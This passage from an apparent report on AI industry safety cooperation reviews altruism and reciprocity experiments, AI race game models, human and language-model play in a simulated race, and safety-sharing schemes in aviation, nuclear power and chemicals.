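Students in cities may not be typical of humanity, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues took similar games to small societies around the world. One was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer. In industrial societies, about two thirds of offers are between 40% and 50%, and responders usually reject offers below 20%. The lowest average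 offer the team found was 26%, among the Machiguenga of the Amazon, still far more than a purely selfish proposer would need to give.

Henrich et al. (2006) also used a game in which an onlooker could pay to fine someone who had shared unfairly with a third person. People played once, anonymously, with others from their own village. In every society, people were more likely to punish less equal splits, though their willingness to punish varied a great deal. The British Psychological Society notes that the societies that punished most were also the most generous, and that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby warned against reading too much into the results.

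One reason for caution is that people who are generous in a game played once may be carrying over habits from repeated dealings, where generosity is more likely to be returned. For most of human history, people met few complete strangers, so an inclination to treat everyone as someone they might meet again would usually have served them well. The same can happen within one lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes research suggesting that people who were once rewarded for helping keep helping out of habit after the rewards stop.

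Such a habit need not be a mistake. If a lasting exchange of favours is worth 10 times what you give up by helping once, you gain on average by helping anyone you have more than a 10% chance of meeting again. Fehr and some other economists believe humans have a separate tendency to punish cheats, which they call strong reciprocity. They reply that our ancestors met strangers often enough to learn to distinguish people they would meet again from people they wouldn't.

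Whether the behaviour lasts matters more than its origin for predicting what people will do. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people gave generously at first, but gave less and less when nobody could punish free riders. Goodwill between strangers may be enough to start cooperation, but it fades if others exploit it. The stakes in these games were also tiny compared with those in AI.

### Are people ever moved by others' good?

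Psychological egoism is the theory that everything we want for its own sake concerns ourselves. Egoists accept that people help one another, but think they do it to win praise, avoid guilt or stop feeling upset. Batson and Shaw (1991) point out that even someone who gives up a place in a rescue craft might be escaping shame or hoping for a reward after death, or might not realise how great the danger is.

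The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing such explanations. In a 1981 experiment, students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine, who was working with the experimenters, explained after the second trial that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked whether the watcher would take Elaine's place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. Batson also varied the students' empathy with a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine's values were either very similar to their own or very different.

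If empathetic people help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can easily leave. Students with little empathy for Elaine did behave this way. Those with more empathy were very willing to help even when they could easily leave, as Batson would expect if they wanted Elaine to stop suffering. But in a later experiment, when students learned that the shocks would be clearly painful, even empathetic ones tended to leave if they could.

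An egoist can object that leaving the room does not stop someone from thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could forget a victim, and found that empathy led to helping even when they expected to forget easily. Batson's team also tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet, and some believed that nobody would know whether they had offered to spend time with her. Those who felt more empathy offered more help whether or not anyone would know.

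The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges Batson's evidence for altruism impressive but inconclusive. Students who believed in God may have feared divine punishment even when the experimenter couldn't know what they had done. People may also want to follow a norm for its own sake, which is neither egoism nor concern for the victim. Batson's students were thinking about one person in trouble, but an engineer at an AI company who decides how thoroughly to test a model rarely has a particular victim in mind. A professional norm of careful testing might therefore influence the engineer more than empathy does, and following it would not require altruism.

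Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to settle the matter with an evolutionary argument in 1998. Children survive better if their parents look after them. A purely egoistic parent would do so only because the child's distress caused the parent pain and the parent believed that helping was the best way to end it. If either the pain or the belief were missing, the parent would not help. A parent who also wanted the child to be well for its own sake would have a more direct reason to help, so evolution should have favoured parents with both kinds of motive. A defender of egoism can answer that pain reliably makes us pull a hand from a fire, and evolution could have made a child's distress just as hard to ignore. The argument therefore makes altruistic motives plausible without proving that they exist. It also concerns only care for one's own children, so goodwill towards strangers needs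 further support.

### From people to firms

Owning part of a rival gives a firm a reason to help it, much as kinship does among relatives. If a firm owns a tenth of its rival, a step that costs it $1 is worthwhile if the rival gains more than $10, just as in Hamilton's rule with *r* = 0.1. Google, for example, both competes with Anthropic and invests in it. A small stake would not justify letting the rival win a race, but it might justify sharing a safety finding if the firm loses little by doing so and the rival benefits a lot.

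Reputation carries over to firms more easily. Customers, recruits and regulators can all avoid a firm with a bad record if they know about it. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice soon makes the news, whereas few outsiders would find out if a developer skipped tests on a model it used only internally. Reputation should therefore protect customers better than it protects the public from hidden risks.

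Anger is a less reliable motive for punishment in companies than in individuals. Fehr and Gächter's players punished free riders even though it cost them money, but a board will usually ask what the firm would gain from punishing a rival, and may decide to leave it to someone else. Individual employees sometimes risk their careers to reveal that their employer has cut safety tests, although the benefit goes mostly to others. Colleagues who feel that the report shames or endangers them may retaliate, just as some of Herrmann's players punished those who had contributed.

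Market competition also selects for profit, whatever people's motives are. If a careful firm grows by 20% a year and an equally large careless one by 50%, the careful firm's share of their combined size falls from a half to a quarter in five years. The law adds to the pressure, since directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the public interest. They may accept lower profits for safety, but investors can still move their money to a rival that does not.

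Selection between groups does not solve this problem, because the groups here are firms, and selection between firms favours whatever helps a firm grow, including trust among colleagues, long hours and loyalty. It does not favour restraint towards rivals in the same way, because part of the benefit goes to the rivals. For group selection to favour restraint, careful industries would have to outlast reckless ones and replace them. There is only one frontier AI industry, or two if the Chinese developers count separately, and a large enough disaster would leave no careful industry to take over. The loyalty that helps colleagues cooperate can also make it harder for them to argue for slowing down.

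Some cooperation needs no altruism. Biologists need no special explanation for the evolution of behaviour that benefits both the actor and others, as when an animal joins a herd and makes itself and the others safer. A developer that publishes a remedy for a dangerous fault may be in this position if an accident at any firm would bring strict regulation on them all. But if publishing is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to its rival, a firm that wants the highest profit will publish, while one that cares mainly about its lead will not, because its rival gains more. Safety information should therefore flow more freely when firms are competing for profits than when they expect one winner to take everything.

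Founders and employees can still act on other motives. A founder who controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can accept lower profits without fear of dismissal. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their objections carry weight. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter in favour of pacing in July 2026. Resigning is a less certain way to change a firm. It may embarrass the employer, but if the people who worry most about safety leave first, the firm is left with staff who worry less about it.

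Concern for others does not always lead to restraint either. A researcher who believes a rival would be reckless with powerful AI may conclude that the best way to protect the public is to build it first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that belief counts as enmity, and it makes a team cut back on safety just as greed would.

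## Experiments in which people and AI models play an AI race

Researchers have also tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. The main experiment is based on an evolutionary model that predicts reciprocity will help in some races and fail in others.

### Reciprocity when the prize is near or distant

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two teams that must each complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The teams share a small income from AI products at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

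A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, as in tit for tat. Now and then a team compares its results with another's and tends to adopt the more successful strategy, so strategies spread by imitation without any team having to work out which is best.

If the prize is near, it matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is 100 and *s* is 1.5. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per unit of time, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts for 1.5 times as much. Ignoring the income, the payoffs are:

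- both safe: 50 each
- both unsafe: 75(1 − *p*) each
- one safe and one unsafe: 0 for the safe team and 150(1 − *p*) for the unsafe one

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 33% (in general, 1 − 1/*s*). But safe strategies prevail only if *p* is above 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)), the level above which safety is the better choice against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between these two levels, teams end up unsafe even though all would do better if all were safe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67% and a stag hunt above that.

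Reciprocity does not help here. By the time a conditionally safe team learns that its rival is unsafe, it has fallen half a step behind. Both teams then move at the same speed, so the conditionally safe team never catches up and gets no more of the prize than a team that stayed safe throughout.

If the prize is distant, a bad first step hardly matters, because most of a team's money comes from its income at each step. In one example, each team earns 1 per step if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe team earns 0.6. When nobody detects unsafe work, the formulas imply that unconditional safety beats unsafe development only if *p* is above 64%, while conditional safety does so above 25%. The 25% figure is probably too low, because the formulas leave out the setback risk that a conditionally safe team runs when it works unsafely in response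 to the other team. Including that risk raises the figure to 50%, which is still below the 64% for unconditional safety.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the prize is distant, since two unsafe teams can earn more than two safe ones. But they measure social welfare as the average payoff to the teams, which ignores harm to the public. They also find that adding teams makes unsafe development more common when the prize is near, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. An earlier draft, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), warns that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions.

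### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each person played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. As in the example above, each company earned 1 per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was safe, it earned 0.6 and the other earned 2.4. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

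A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. Each player could see the other's past moves, earnings, progress and risk.

Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone who chose it half the time under the 60% cap therefore faced a 30% risk. These are a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout:

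| Cap on risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With the 60% and 90% caps, the game looks like a stag hunt, but players could also play safe in some rounds and unsafe in others. Under the 90% cap, a player who made one unsafe move in a nine-round race against an always-safe rival would win by half a step, with only a 10% risk of a setback. That is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. Even a cautious player therefore had a reason to make one unsafe move, and the rival had a reason to respond in kind.

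Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose safe development more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time under both caps, although the higher cap cut expected earnings by three quarters for two players who always chose unsafe development. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people chose it 64% of the time, so they did respond to the level of risk, but only weakly.

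### The rival's last move and falling behind

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round. They had not planned these analyses, so the results are more likely to be flukes than a confirmed prediction would be. In their logistic regression, a positive coefficient means higher odds of an unsafe choice. The last column shows how each coefficient would change a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development.

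| | Coefficient | *p*-value | New chance of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Player's first move was unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 55% |

By the same calculation, a player one step further behind would have a 57% chance. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute this to a fear of falling behind. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take more risk.

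The evidence for this effect is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just made safe moves. When a player has just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, being ahead is instead associated with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler regression with a single coefficient for race position, the effect is not significant. One possible reason is that unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many of the people who like taking risks, which could hide a real fear of falling behind.

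The link with the rival's last move is more consistent, but it too depends on the method. In the regression planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others overall, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Two people who both happen to like risk can look as though they are copying each other. An experimenter could test for this by having a computer choose one player's moves at random.

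### Adding a strategy that starts unsafe

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy to the model, in which a player starts unsafe and then copies the rival. If players reliably imitate successful strategies, always being unsafe does best under the 10% cap, the new strategy under the 60% cap and conditional safety under the 90% cap. Two players using the new strategy stay unsafe because each keeps copying the other.

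Conditional safety does well under the 90% cap because it loses to an always-unsafe rival by half a step and so avoids the setback. In a nine-round race, it earns 16.6 units, while the winning rival can expect only 11.8.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version of the model predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time under the three caps. The actual figures were 64%, 56% and 56%. To fit the data better, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very unreliable. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 50 units more switches only 62% of the time, while random choice would give 50%. The model shows how conditional play could keep a race unsafe, but the fit is weak evidence that this happened.

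### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose unsafe development.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
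| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which made unsafe choices 22% of the time in the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so 33% of the time. Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option under the lowest cap and almost never did under the highest. Two identical players who never change their choice would earn more by being unsafe under the lowest cap and safe under the highest.

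An AI model can make unsafe choices about as often as people do and still play differently. In the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano made unsafe choices 54% of the time and people 56%. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next choice, the rival's last move received 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices and only 7% in predicting GPT-5.4 nano's. People also played in more varied ways than GPT-5 nano. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people's games included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's fell into three.

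Instructions affected the models much more than measured attitudes to risk affected people. Among the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very tolerant of risk rather than very averse to it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The wording of instructions could therefore matter a great deal if developers let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

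They also ran races with three, four and five players, with only the two GPT nano models. GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of players rose. This is a poor test of the prediction that more teams mean more danger, because the payoffs changed as well. When all players chose safely, each earned 0.33 per round in a three-player race, earned nothing in a four-player race and lost 0.2 in a five-player race, because more companies shared the same income while each paid the full cost of its precautions.

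### How far the results apply to companies

People who took risks in the experiment endangered only their own earnings, whereas AI developers' risks also fall on others, which gives developers less reason to be careful. On the other hand, players who lost the race avoided the setback, whereas a developer that falls behind can still be harmed by a disaster the leader causes. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often companies would cut corners.

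The prize was also only £2, and the players were strangers with no reputation to protect. They could not talk, sign an agreement or call in an auditor. They could respond to an unsafe rival only by acting unsafely themselves, whereas players in some public-goods experiments could fine free riders. Companies have more options, such as reporting a rival to a regulator or withholding information from it.

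Unlike AI developers, the players had an accurate record of everything their rival had done, yet more than half their choices were unsafe. Seeing what a rival has done may therefore achieve little if the rivals cannot also agree on what each should do. However, the experiment had no group that played without the record, so its results cannot show how much the record helped.

The race was also short, and the prize was much larger than what players could earn along the way. Spread over nine rounds, the 100-unit prize comes to about 11 units per round, while a player could earn at most 2.4 from a single round. Han and colleagues expect reciprocity to fail when the prize is near, as it was here. The same experiment with a distant prize would be a better guide to how developers behave when they expect to compete for many years, but nobody has run it yet.

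If falling behind does make companies less careful, an agreement between the leaders will be hardest to extend to the firms chasing them. Those firms have the most to gain from a risky shortcut, and if they take one, the leaders could be tempted to do the same. Leaders could make shortcuts less tempting to weaker rivals by giving them safety tools, so that being careful would slow them down less.

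## Safety cooperation in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

For decades, companies in older dangerous industries have had ways to cooperate that the players in that experiment lacked. U.S. airlines share information about hazards, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and chemical manufacturers adopted common standards that nobody enforced for years.

### Reporting mistakes in aviation

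In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that United had shared news of its incident only within the company. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had also heard about it but did not know what to do with the information.

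TWA's pilots were never warned because the airlines had no channel for such warnings and pilots had good reason to keep their mistakes to themselves. Rivalry does not explain it, since United would have lost nothing by warning them. The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in the first six months. The pilots' union objected that the FAA should not receive the reports because it can suspend a pilot's licence. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running a new Aviation Safety Reporting System.

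Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the sender for details. They return the strip with the sender's name, which serves as proof of reporting, and destroy the original. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a person who reported it within ten days still avoids a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person has had no other in the past five years.

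Suppose the FAA has a chance *q* of discovering a pilot's violation on its own, and the penalty is F. A pilot who stays silent then faces an average penalty of *q*F. Reporting to an agency that would use the report as evidence brings the full penalty F, but reporting to NASA brings none, so even a selfish pilot should report to NASA. By the end of 2023 NASA had received almost 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts. Reports had risen from about 400 a month early on to more than 8,800, which suggests that crews trust the system but is not evidence of whether flying became safer. NASA cannot order anyone to remove a hazard. When it passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles in 2023, the airport chose to repaint them.

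### Pooling data from competing airlines

In February 1997, after a series of airline crashes, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The same year, the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which identifies hazards and develops remedies that airlines adopt voluntarily. Members have adopted more than 100 of these remedies, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). An airline can decline a remedy, but FAA inspectors check whether it has considered the risks CAST identified and may inspect it more often if it has not.

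Since 2007 a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has also helped CAST by combining flight-recorder data and employees' reports from many airlines. An airline would hesitate to give its rivals a record of its near misses, so the data goes to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. According to ASIAS's *About* page, each airline still owns its data, no other participant can see it directly, and nobody may use it to punish. Each airline can compare itself with an anonymous average. MITRE had to convince the participants that it could protect their data and keep it anonymous. By 2018 the programme covered 99% of US commercial airline operations.

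Pooled data can reveal patterns that a single airline might miss. Pilots had begun to distrust alarms that warn of nearby terrain because many seemed false. ASIAS identified what was triggering the unnecessary alarms, and CAST developed two remedies. Pilots then reported fewer unnecessary alarms.

Companies also worry that journalists or lawyers will obtain what they share with the FAA. The FAA argued in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) that companies would be reluctant to share information without protection from disclosure. On 28 October 2026 it finalised an order that generally exempts such information from freedom of information requests if companies provide it through the US Aviation Safety Team, an umbrella body that includes CAST. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the protection may last indefinitely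 but does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. The protected information includes whether a company has adopted a recommended remedy, so the public may never learn which companies have not adopted one.

Secrecy can limit the regulator too. The *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) found that FAA inspectors wanted access to national trends so they could check whether problems at other airlines were also a risk at the ones they oversaw.

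Collecting safety data does not help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Price (2026) reported in a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, that aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. Reporting systems also held more than 18 accounts of close calls a year on average, but the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for failing to analyse the danger properly or act in time, and the Army for taking little part in safety reporting. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026)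 reports other causes, including a helicopter route that the FAA had placed too close to the landing path.

### How much safer cooperation made flying

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, or about 16% a year. ASIAS can have contributed very little to this, because its own timeline shows that CAST announced an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate in 2007, a year before ASIAS completed its first study.

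CAST's share of the credit is harder to judge, because the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. For example, engineers invented the terrain alarms, the FAA required them on airliners, and airlines' shared data made pilots more willing to believe them. CAST's work also covered the whole industry, so there is no comparable group of American airlines that went without it. Fatal crashes are so rare that the choice of years affects the result. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period the FAA describes. The evidence that cooperation removed particular hazards is therefore much stronger than any estimate of its effect on the overall death rate.

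### What Boeing did not disclose

Manufacturers did not share everything they knew. Boeing had planned to build a new aircraft but decided in 2011 to upgrade its existing 737 instead, after its European rival Airbus brought out the fuel-efficient A320neo. Roll Call's *House committee* (2020) explains that a key goal was to let airlines fly the new model, the 737 MAX, without training pilots in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary.

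The MAX had larger engines, which affected its stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. A different crew had overcome the same fault on the same plane the day before by switching off power to part of the tail, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. In March 2019, MCAS also brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

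The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote, found that Boeing had concealed the existence of the MCAS software from pilots. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test, and no rule required it to. Boeing also delivered aircraft knowing that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of them.

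Boeing staff decided in 2013 not to present MCAS as a new function, because they feared that calling it new would raise costs and bring more scrutiny and training requirements. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the decision. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to such employees, and in a 2016 Boeing survey 39% of those who responded said they felt undue pressure.

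Aviation's information-sharing systems were a poor fit for this problem because they collect information mainly from aircraft in service, while Boeing's information about MCAS came from design and testing. Boeing's incentives also differed from those of airlines reporting a common hazard. Confusing taxiway markings endanger every airline, and no airline wins customers by keeping quiet about them. Only Boeing's aircraft had the MCAS flaw, and disclosing it might have delayed the MAX and sent buyers to Airbus.

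Competition was one of several causes. Boeing's engineers misjudged how pilots would react, and the committee also blamed weak oversight by the FAA. Concealing the fault eventually hurt Boeing too. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, in the United States for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. An executive who looked far enough ahead would have disclosed the fault, but Boeing's managers were focused on the schedule and had a clock in their conference room counting down to the first flight.

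### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar fault 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. The accident turned the public against nuclear power in general, and by the end of the year US nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

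The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says that the utilities supported INPO because they recognised that what any one of them did affected all the others. The sociologist Joseph Rees used the same idea for the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation and calls it "communitarian", because the companies enforced standards as members of a community.

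INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to examine each plant. They apply standards stricter than the law requires and report their findings to the utility's chief executive. In the period that Rees studied, INPO rated each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public did not see the ratings, but once a year INPO's president showed them, with the plants' names, to a room full of chief executives. The head of a utility with a badly rated plant faced colleagues whose own plants might close if that plant had an accident.

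Insurance added financial pressure. The utilities' joint insurer covers only INPO members and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. With about 100 reactors in the country, a careless operator with one reactor would pay only about a hundredth of the excess, and the other operators would pay the rest. They therefore have a financial reason to watch that operator.

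### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In December 1984 INPO found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, met privately with the company's two top executives in April 1986, and the head of the NRC met with the chief executive later that year, but the rating improved only to 4.

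On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses told the company's own investigators that almost every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point. Some described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and one recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The company then asked INPO for a panel of five industry advisers, but sent its recovery plan to the NRC without a proper review by them. Its managers blamed the operators, but INPO and the panel held the managers responsible. In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. The company at first refused to show INPO the investigators' interviews, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

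In January 1988 Pate bypassed the managers and sent a committee of the company's board a letter setting out the whole history. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter accepting that management was fully responsible for failing to correct the problems (Austin, 1988). Within weeks Austin resigned and the chief executive took early retirement. The plant restarted in 1989.

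INPO therefore noticed the trouble 27 months before the shutdown but could not make the company deal with it. Its ratings and private warnings did not change the managers' behaviour, and neither did the NRC's complaints. The managers lost their jobs only after the NRC had ordered the plant closed and Pate had appealed to the board, which could dismiss them. INPO's expertise gave the board a reason to act, but without the shutdown the board might have ignored Pate too.

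### Regional monopolies

Most of the utilities that founded INPO were regional monopolies. State regulators set their prices to cover their costs, so a utility could usually pass the cost of safety on to its customers, who could not switch to a less careful supplier. A utility also lost nothing by teaching its methods to another. AI developers do not have these advantages, so INPO's success is weaker evidence that they will cooperate on safety than the small number of companies and the shared danger in both industries might suggest.

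Many states opened their electricity markets to competition starting in the late 1990s, which provides some evidence of how much the monopolies mattered. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's lid. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had missed the problem, and the NRC had let the plant's owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision.

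But one bad case does not show that competition made plants less safe in general. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared plants sold to companies in competitive markets with plants that stayed under price regulation. She found no sign that safety had deteriorated at the plants sold, and some measures improved. Safety and profit often go together at a nuclear plant, because a plant that breaks down earns nothing. Competition between power plants is also unlike a race, since a plant can sell its electricity next year even if a rival produces more this year.

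American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO was founded. The average reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules on training and equipment after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

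INPO has remained influential. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO now monitors plants continuously between inspections and lets each plant compare its performance with the whole industry's. INPO also works closely with the regulator and helped write *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the government's latest account of nuclear safety under an international treaty.

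### Chemical companies without an enforcer

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes that covered areas including pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. But they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

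Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They studied more than 3,000 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using a public register in which plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so they could judge whether a company was cleaner or dirtier than others in the same line of business and whether it was improving.

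King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better image.

A simple calculation shows why a company might join and then do little. Suppose membership is worth *b* to a company's reputation and following the codes costs *c*. If nobody checks, a company that follows them gains *b* − *c* and one that ignores them gains *b*. If the association expels a company that ignores them with probability *d*, following them is the better choice when

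*db* > *c*.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the association would have to expel such companies more than 40% of the time, but under Responsible Care the expulsion rate, *d*, was zero.

Companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their emissions. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Total pollution from all the plants fell by about 4% a year over the same period, so membership cannot explain the decline. The public register and stricter air-pollution laws are more likely causes.

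The same two economists found a better result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents at the average member's plant by about two thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The codes may have helped companies act in their own interest, but could not make them pay to protect outsiders.

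In 2002 the association decided to require members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. This made it harder for a company to claim compliance without doing anything. However, a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing pollution and safety, not that its emissions are low.

### Which of these conditions AI developers share

The five factors that favour cooperation help to explain why these efforts turned out so differently:

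| | Airlines reporting common hazards | Nuclear utilities in INPO | Chemical companies before outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Yes: a neutral body protects the data | Yes: other utilities help inspect each plant | No: companies assess themselves |
| Shared upside | Yes: all learn from one another's mistakes | Yes: reliable plants produce more power | Partly: a better image, even for those that do nothing |
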